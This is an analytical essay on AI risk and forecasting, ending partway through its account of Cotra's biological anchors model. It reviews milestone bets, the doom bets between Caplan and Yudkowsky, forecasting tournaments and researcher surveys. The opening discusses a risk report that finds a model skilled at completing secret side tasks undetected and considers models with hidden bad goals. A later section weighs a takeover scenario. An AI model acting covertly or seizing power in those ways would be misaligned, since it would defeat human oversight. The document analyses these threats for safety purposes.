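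Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that risk is low because models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them has severe, pervasive bad goals that nobody has noticed. If one did, the company's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This last claim is modest, so the case depends mostly on the other two. A month later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which weakens the claim about covert abilities. The case for low risk therefore depends increasingly on models' inclinations, which are harder to test than their abilities, especially when models may know they are being tested.

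### Whether defenders would keep up

In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are now. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

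He supports this with rough arithmetic about airborne disease. Better air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. With an 18-fold cut, each case would lead to at most about one more, so the disease could hardly spread.

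The result depends on nearly everyone having these protections. If clean air reaches only half the places where people infect each other, transmission falls to a quarter in those places and stays the same elsewhere, so total transmission falls only to 62.5% of its original level. If all three measures have half coverage, each independent of the others, the combined reduction drops from 18-fold to about 2.9-fold. At 90% coverage it is about 11-fold, and measles could still spread among people with no immunity.

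Buterin thinks the defence does not have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would fail, even partially, would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. That is reasonable if the AI can safely wait, but less convincing if it expects people to replace it soon.

In cybersecurity he expects defenders to win in the end, because once everyone has excellent tools for finding bugs, developers can run them before releasing their code and leave attackers nothing to find. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some of their models' cyber skills for vetted users, which gives defenders a head start. It is also likely to become easier to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable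 form in 30 hours. But repairs protect only those who install them, and old software stays in use for decades.

An AI might also persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes that each person have their own AI, loyal to them, to check what they see and hear. He admits that getting everyone to use one would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and programmers did.

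One of the three main replies to Buterin is that attack can be much cheaper than defence. An attacker needs only one laboratory or one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to protect every building and every computer. This imbalance is more serious for biology than for software, because a software fix can be copied for almost nothing and an air filter can't.

Another reply is that defences spread slowly, for the same reasons that firms and institutions adopt AI slowly. Buterin agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but answers that *AI 2027* doesn't describe today's world. His answer works against the *AI 2027* scenario, where robots build factories at enormous speed, but not against someone misusing a model in 2027 or 2028, before such robots exist.

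The most important reply is that one AI may be far ahead of all the others. The defence Buterin describes requires that the leading AI does not control everyone's police and armed forces, cannot hack all their defences at once and does not dominate what people read and hear. He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Whether that happens depends largely on the feedback loop in AI research. If a company can make ten years of progress in six months, a rival six months behind is in effect ten years of progress behind.

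*Review: AI 2027*, in Inference Magazine, doubts that a lead would matter so much. The reviewer thinks automated researchers would speed up progress much less than the scenario assumes, because they would be short of computing power for experiments. New AI weapons would also appear in a world that already has nuclear deterrence, where each side has strong reasons to keep the other from feeling cornered. This is a good argument about how governments would behave, but deterrence works less well on an AI that has no territory to lose.

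Buterin concludes that spreading AI widely is safer than helping one well-meaning company win, because a single dominant AI would leave no defence if it went wrong. This conflicts with the biosecurity forecasts, in which the strongest models stay closed in the safest scenario. Wide access protects people against a dominant AI but makes misuse easier, so the better policy depends on which danger comes first. The tests of 2026 suggest that misuse will come first, at least in cybersecurity.

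Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, and says his arguments become more compelling the longer it takes. Filters and secure hardware that take ten years to install would be in place before a superintelligence that arrived in 2040, but would offer almost no protection against one that arrived in 2028.

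## Bets on milestones made in the early 2020s

Several people who disagreed about AI in the early 2020s bet on milestones or published exact probabilities for them. Most of the deadlines have passed or are close, so the results give some idea of who judged the pace of progress better.

The best-documented bet began within days of the April 2022 LessWrong post. Barnett and Besiroglu thought its claim of imminent danger "strongly overstated" and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven events and bet that no more than one of them would happen, either by 1 January 2026 at even odds or by 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 in their favour.

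In the 2030 version, they risked $1 to gain $3, so the bet was worth making if they thought their chance of winning was above one in four. Barnett said he expected to lose. Anyone on the other side had to be more than 75% sure that at least two of the events would happen to expect a profit.

Only two people made bets. One, who goes by Tomás B., staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version. The other, Nathan Helm-Burger, staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

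### The seven events

| Event | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Probably met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, but the average could hide weak subjects |
| A company trains one model with over 10³⁰ calculations, or with computing power worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The first is far off, but the second has probably happened |
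| A model scores over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Met in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% |
| A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with its first answer | Almost certainly within reach, though companies now report harder tests |
| An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
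| A robot washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, breaking none and taking less than 120% of a person's time | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No public figures show that Tesla has met it |

The MATH score and the Olympiad medal are enough to decide the 2026 bet, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost by July 2025 at the latest. They could have disputed the MATH score, because their rules excluded models that had seen the test questions in training, and some researchers suspected that models had. But if the MATH score had been thrown out, the training run would probably have counted as the second event.

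xAI's Grok 4 was a borderline case for that condition. Training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so the run would take roughly 350 million chip-hours. That would cost more than $1 billion in 2022 dollars if the cheapest big cloud company charged more than about $3 per chip-hour, which is close to the actual price in 2025. Companies have very likely trained larger models since.

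Robots are much further from meeting their condition. Barnett and Besiroglu required an error rate below 1% in ordinary kitchens, with published failure rates and times. In July 2026, Jin (2026) reported in *Робот Unitree G1 научился убирать вещи, загружать посудомойку и выполнять другие дела* that a humanoid robot had learned to load a dishwasher, which is only part of the job. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes robots cleaning a reporter's flat in October while people a few miles away steered them. The company, Tau, sells cheap cleaning partly to collect training data, because there is no store of data on skills such as how hard to press a mop that compares to the internet's text. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, published in December, DeGeurin (2026) still counted folding a single towel among the hardest things robots do.

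The Tesla condition is difficult to settle because Tesla itself would have to publish a rate that included the mistakes its drivers prevented. In 2022, a reader suggested counting any company's self-driving cars, since the big advances might come from Waymo or another rival. That would have been a better test of the technology.

### How the bettors came to concede

Barnett started to doubt the bet within three months. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model got over 50% on MATH, where the best earlier score had been 6.9%. He then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. The 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, so it was not a fair measure of what larger models could do. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

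He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought that he hadn't lost yet but very probably would, and that any win would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

Barnett's own review of the seven conditions is unusually frank. He was "quite shocked" by the poor reasoning behind nearly all of them:

- On MMLU, random guessing already gets 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years.
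- The computing power used for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. Simply continuing that trend for three and a half years would have lost them the training-run condition.
- About 80% of the MATH problems were routine.
- The APPS tests were so loose that incorrect programs could pass them, as DeepMind's work on its AlphaCode system had shown.
- On the Olympiad, they had relied on Christiano, who may have exaggerated how hard a gold medal is to get.
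- On Tesla, Barnett had wanted a standard of roughly human driving, but had not worked out what that meant in miles. He later thought 100,000 miles was not very far.
- On the dishwashing robot, he still suspected that they were right.

Most of these are mistakes about the tests rather than about AI. Barnett and Besiroglu had trusted other people's descriptions of the benchmarks, which they could have checked in an afternoon. Most of the people who might have bet against them had trusted those descriptions too, and Barnett gives this as the reason so few did.

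The distinction can also become an excuse for changing a forecast too little. In mid-2022 Barnett said he had mainly learned that MATH was easy, not that language models were good at mathematics, and he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. Another forum member objected that he should have moved it further if weak old models had hidden what newer ones could do. Barnett roughly agreed by the end of the year, after he realized from ChatGPT that he had underestimated GPT-3.

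### Why Barnett still expected to wait until 2047

In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (December 2022) gave a median of 2047 and a most likely year of around 2035 for transformative AI, by which he meant the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. When a reader told him in 2023 that conceding the bet should move his forecast to 2025–2029, he replied that it depended on the event. His median for AI that does very well in college exams had moved over two years from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

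He expected a long wait mostly because of delays outside the laboratory. He allowed three to ten years for regulation (he had earlier imagined twenty), some chance of war or another catastrophe, and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. If none of these applied, he leaned slightly towards transformative AI before 2039.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't answer the LessWrong post. Barnett himself wrote that AI could well be general and dangerous long before it made the economy grow by 30% a year. Another forum member added that rules against replacing workers would hardly delay the danger. So someone could accept both 2047 as the date for 30% growth and 2029 as the date for dangerous AI.

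Whether the lost bet supports the post is a separate question, and Bayes' rule gives a rough answer. Suppose that if dangerous AI really is coming by 2029, there was a 95% chance of seeing at least two of the seven events by 2026. The effect of seeing them then depends on how likely they were anyway, in a world where dangerous AI comes later:

| Chance of two or more events if danger comes later | A 30% belief in danger by 2029 becomes | A 5% belief becomes |
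|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 34% | 6% |

The first row roughly fits what Barnett and Besiroglu must have thought when they offered even odds. The second is closer to Barnett's view after he had studied the benchmarks. On that later view, their loss is only slight evidence for the post's claims. It is stronger evidence that the two of them judged short-term progress poorly, so anyone who had relied on their judgement had reason to change their mind by more.

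A win would have been far more informative. No outcome of the bet could have confirmed the short-timeline view, but a win could have come close to refuting it. With the figures in the first row, no more than one event by 2026 would have lowered the probability of that view from 30% to about 4%.

The pattern of results slightly favours the post. Its author said in the discussion that MMLU and APPS were the most likely of the seven conditions to be met in the world the post imagined, followed by the two mathematics conditions, and that driving and handling objects might lag well behind. Barnett had replied that he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. By late 2026 AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis but still couldn't reliably empty a dishwasher, so this combination is at least possible for AI short of AGI.

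### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for decades about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in some year up to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, February 2022). Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests.

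Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely and were surprised by the result. Google DeepMind announced that its system had reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 (Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), two days after OpenAI announced its own gold-medal result. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as DeepMind's announcement, noted that both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

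The sixth problem was the hardest under Christiano's rules, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen that year. It nearly happened in 2024, when a DeepMind system solved the sixth problem. But under his rules, the third problem counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the system failed to solve the third.

A former Olympiad silver medallist warned Christiano in 2022 that the gap between his two figures was too small. The medallist reasoned that a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem, and that geometry and some kinds of algebra looked easy for machines. The results bear this out, since Christiano's forecast was worst where an AI could collect points from easier problems. Christiano had said that such luck was the main way he might lose.

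Christiano had proposed in advance that if an AI won gold, people who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because he gave the event twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, because he gave that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Christiano therefore stood to lose more credit than he could gain. Even so, a two-to-one ratio is a modest change. It moves someone from 50% to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky over Christiano, based on one question that neither man had studied for more than a few hours.

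In July 2025, on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano set out how he would settle the forecast, and he later confirmed that the answer was yes. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are for a machine (he competed at the Olympiad in 2008), but he didn't think this was the main reason for his miss. Progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which is about what one would expect when an event he had given an 8% chance happens.

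He had also said that a gold medal would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. By November 2026 he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, so his views have changed much more than this one surprise would justify.

### Marcus's offers to Musk and Brundage

Gary Marcus has twice offered to bet against Elon Musk's AI forecasts, but Musk accepted neither offer. After Musk said in May 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't arrive by then. Marcus named five tasks: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of working code from a description, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won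 if AI could do three of them by the end of 2029. In 2024 Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's newer forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus. On 30 December 2024, they listed ten tasks, leaving out cooking so that the result wouldn't depend on robots. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Judges can count a task as done if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried.

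Brundage risks ten dollars to win one, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. That is high confidence for a bet on ten separate tasks. If the tasks were independent, each would need about an 89% chance of success.

The bet has about thirteen months left. Six of the tasks are things ordinary adults or experts do, such as learning a new video game within hours or writing a legal brief with no invented cases. The other four are a Pulitzer-standard book, an Oscar-standard screenplay, a Nobel-standard discovery and the conversion of proofs. Even if AI can do all of the first six, Brundage needs two of the last four to win.

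Converting proofs looks likely to be one of them. Claude has already done it for Fermat's Last Theorem, although the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. Brundage's best hope for the other is probably the discovery task. AI has solved very famous problems in mathematics, but the judges would have to decide that the work was "paradigm-shifting" and that people had little part in it. Marcus disputes this about the Riemann proof. Brundage could easily lose the bet even if he is right that AI will be extraordinarily capable by the end of 2027.

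### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who expects human extinction can't collect on an ordinary bet, because nobody would be left to pay, so the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth.

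Doubling the money looks like a 50% chance of doom, but part of the second $100 is just interest. Let p be the probability that the world ends and r the yearly interest rate after inflation. Yudkowsky could invest the $100 for 13 years, and he expects to repay $200 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

The bet pays for Yudkowsky if his own probability is higher than this, and for Caplan if his is lower. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second bet on the same terms, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500 by the same date. Since that bet lasts just under four years, interest matters much less:

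| Yearly interest after inflation | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The 2017 bet amounts to a loan at 5.5% interest. Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below that level, and he thinks they are far more likely to rise above it than humanity is to be wiped out. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card could accept his money without believing in doom. The 2026 bet is better evidence of what the borrower believes, because doubling the money in under four years means paying at least 19% a year above inflation, and few people with a bank account would borrow at that rate.

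Each bet implies only an upper or lower limit on each bettor's probability, and even that assumes they were betting to make money. Yudkowsky was betting partly for another reason. Caplan had won all his public bets, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to save the world.

Refusals to bet are even less informative, because someone with an alarming view can still be right to refuse. On the 2017 terms, a person who gives a 30% chance of extinction by 2030 would expect to repay 70% of $200, or $140, while the $100 received would grow to only $129 at 2% interest. This person would be right to refuse, and would be right to refuse the 2026 bet even if they put the chance of extinction at 40%.

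The bet's date and event also have to match the bettor's forecast. Someone who expected the worse ending of *AI 2027*, in which the catastrophe comes in mid-2030, would have to repay Caplan six months before it. People who fear losing control more than extinction would lose the bet even if their fear came true, since there would still be humans on the surface.

Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and thinks they would if they believed what they said. This argument has some force against anyone who claims to be nearly certain of catastrophe, but little against someone who puts the chance at 30%, because that person will probably still be alive in 2030 and have to repay the debt. Banks also don't make large, long-term loans without security, and many people who expect dangerous AI soon would rather keep their savings to spend on preventing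 it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply a similar argument to whole markets. If investors expected transformative AI soon, whether it made everyone rich or killed them, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. When the three wrote, rates for 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors thought such AI was far off or they were badly wrong. But an investor who spots the mistake can't easily profit from it, because the payoff comes when money has lost most of its value, and one person's extra spending doesn't move world interest rates. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect an upheaval, but weaker evidence that the few who do are mistaken.

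Money can also lose its value well before extinction, since someone who thinks people will have lost control by 2028 may have no use for winnings in 2030, even if everyone is still alive. This problem affected Barnett and Besiroglu's offer too. Even if certain of winning, Helm-Burger stood to gain only $500 on a $1,500 stake in a little under eight years. That is less than 4% a year, and an index fund would probably have paid better. Helm-Burger took the bet anyway to show that the belief was serious.

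Bets work better on milestones that come while money still matters. Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, have a 20-year bet on the size of the world economy. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky accepts that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Either man should be able to collect if he wins, but the bet is about growth, and an AI could become dangerous without the economy growing unusually fast first.

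## Surveys, tournaments and models of the early 2020s

Bets reveal the beliefs of only the few people willing to make them. Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask dozens or thousands of people the same questions, and enough of the questions from the early 2020s can now be checked to compare the answers with what happened.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest in August 2021 and reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and three years later it reviewed the forecasters' accuracy in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2025 the Forecasting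 Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August, and in October 2026 he scored his own recent forecasts along with other people's.

For the persuasion tournament, the table shows the probability that forecasters gave to what actually happened.

| Exercise | Who forecast | Question | Prediction | Outcome |
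|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Arrival of transformative AI | Median near 2050 | Open |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Professional forecasters | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| The same | The same | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| The same | The same | Accuracy on images altered to fool the model, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | MATH score | 9.3%; 21.4% | Happened |
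| The same | The same | MMLU score | 7.2%; 25% | Happened |
| The same | The same | Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1%; 43.5% | Happened |
| The same | The same | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3%; 8.6% | Happened |
| Metaculus | Users of the website | Arrival of general AI | About 50 years away, later about five | Open |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2060 | Open |
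| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | The same | Median 2047 | Open |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | Median about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd's scoring | Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| The same | Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| The same | Most forecasters | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April |
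| The same | Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| The same | Most forecasters | Large effects on growth and jobs by late 2026 | None | None |

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The best score on MATH, the set of competition problems that later featured in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, was 6.9% at the time. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast surprised Steinhardt, who thought it was bold. Google published a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the first date the forecasts covered.

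The results on MATH and MMLU were both far outside the range that the forecasters had considered likely. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The group gave about a 75% chance that the 2026 score would be no higher than 50.3%, the score already reached in 2022.

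Results differed across the contest's four benchmarks. Models recognised actions in videos somewhat better than Steinhardt's forecasters expected, but resisted deliberately altered images somewhat worse. The forecasters therefore underestimated what AI could do and slightly overestimated how hard it would be to fool, and this combination is worrying for safety.

He entered his own forecasts for the following year and did much better. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. He ranked the AI experts from the persuasion tournament next, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

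This ranking is rough because it covers only two benchmarks and because the tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants against Metaculus's newer forecasts. Still, some of the errors looked avoidable. When Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%, Steinhardt called it too low because he calculated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

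### The persuasion tournament

The tournament was larger and took longer, with 169 people taking part over four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They moved through four stages in which they could discuss their forecasts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of them had known answers by the time of the 2025 review.

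Across the four AI results in the table, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad gold medal surprised them most. Superforecasters had given it only 2.3%, below the already low forecasts of Christiano (8%) and Yudkowsky (16%).

Better language models produced all four results, so they are clearly not independent evidence for trusting the experts over the superforecasters on AI. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. That is a good reason to prefer the experts on the next benchmark, but a weak reason to accept everything else they believe about AI.

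Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' general skill was not the problem. They also did not underestimate technology in general, since both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

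The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. Neither people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity nor people who think it unlikely can point to a better record in this tournament. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave a 9% chance.

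### Why scores rose so fast

Todd gives one reason for his own mistakes: he had been thinking about test scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Suppose a model's score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months. The two ways of extending that trend soon give very different forecasts:

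| Time from now | Adding two points every six months | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4% | 4% |
| 6 months | 6% | 8% |
| 12 months | 8% | 16% |
| 18 months | 10% | 32% |
| 24 months | 12% | 64% |

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, 4% is at 2, 8% is at 3 and 64% is at 6, so the right-hand column rises by one with each doubling. In percentage points, the same steady progress looks like almost no change followed by a sudden jump.

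A score cannot double past 100%, so the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, are a better measure for higher scores. Steinhardt's forecasters expected the odds on MATH to double once in a year, from about 0.07 to 0.15. The odds reached 1.01, nearly four doublings. A logarithmic scale would therefore have helped but not been enough, because there was also a real jump in ability that year.

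Mathematics may be especially prone to such jumps. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that once a model can do basic arithmetic and algebra reliably, many problems become solvable at once. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 77% of the time solves 7% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 93% of the time solves 48%.

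Forecasters could also have looked at what usually happens to new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Researchers design a test to be hard for current models, and other researchers then work on the weaknesses it exposes. Steinhardt noticed a related mistake in his reasoning about MATH. He had listed several possible sources of improvement and expected only some to work out, but most did.

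### What AI researchers expected

The AI Impacts surveys are the best record of what AI researchers, rather than professional forecasters, believed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Fourteen months earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. Between the two surveys, the 50% date for machines that could do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

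A shift that large in so short a time suggests that the earlier forecasts did not reflect a stable, carefully considered view. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences instead of two, which may explain some of the shift. The more obvious cause is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys.

The wording of a question can change the forecast. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and others for the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of the event stays the same. The question about occupations is also easy to misread, and Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring businesses to adopt the machines, although the survey asked only whether it would be possible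 to build them.

Turning the answers into a single date takes further choices, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a curve to each set of three, then combines the curves. Suppose, to simplify, that someone gives a 10% chance within ten years and about 20% within twenty. These answers don't determine the rest of the curve. If the probability keeps rising in a straight line, the median is 50 years away. If the event instead has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs, the median is 66 years away.

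So the exact year 2047 is not very meaningful. The direction of change is much clearer and is the same for both milestones.

### The date of 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers again. Its report was titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054.

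AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, in November. Between the two, AI settled hundreds of less famous problems. Researchers had expected this to take about thirty years, but it took less than two.

The researchers' median was 2054, so they must have given some chance to an early date. But a forecaster who thought 2026 was plausible would hardly choose a median 28 years later.

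The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 researchers expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2047, but in 2024 they expected the famous mathematics problem to remain unsolved until 2054. Both could happen, since a machine might be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved. It seems more likely that people gave later dates when they pictured a specific and very difficult achievement.

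Other forecasters did better, but few were close to right. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict it. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

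Researchers' forecasts have not always been too late. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looked back after the release of ChatGPT, judged their dates "just right" overall. By then, AI had begun to write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well. Forecasts can be right on average while being much too late for language and much too early for robots. This matters for the 2022 LessWrong post because its author expected danger to come from software.

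### Metaculus and the date of general AI

Metaculus did well in Steinhardt's comparison, but its record on AI is mixed. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy analysed a tournament on the site in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. An earlier analysis, from July 2021, of 64 AI questions had found weak evidence that users expected too much progress. The underestimates of benchmark progress may therefore have been specific to those years.

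The site also has questions about when general AI will arrive. One sets a fairly low bar, and another includes tests of robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait has fallen from fifty years to five, counted from 2025, even for versions that require robotics.

This striking shift shows that Metaculus users now reject their earlier forecasts, but not that their new ones are more accurate, since they could be overreacting. Sarma and colleagues argue that the evidence is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. They call these methods independent, which seems too generous. The people behind them saw the same chatbots, read the same news and often read each other's forecasts, so a shared mistake could easily have moved all three.

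Metaculus users once put general AI fifty years away, and a few years later they put it five years away. If they were consistent, they cannot have thought such a large shift likely when they made the earlier forecast. Either something happened that they had considered improbable, or they had not thought hard about what would change their minds.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential model of the period came from Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one whose effects would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. In outline, it works like this:

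1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody had built one, Cotra used biology as a guide. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. All the animal brains in the history of evolution might have done 10⁴¹. Estimates based on how neural networks learn fall between the two, and Cotra gave these the most weight.
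2. Estimate how much computing power the best-funded project could afford in each future year, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.
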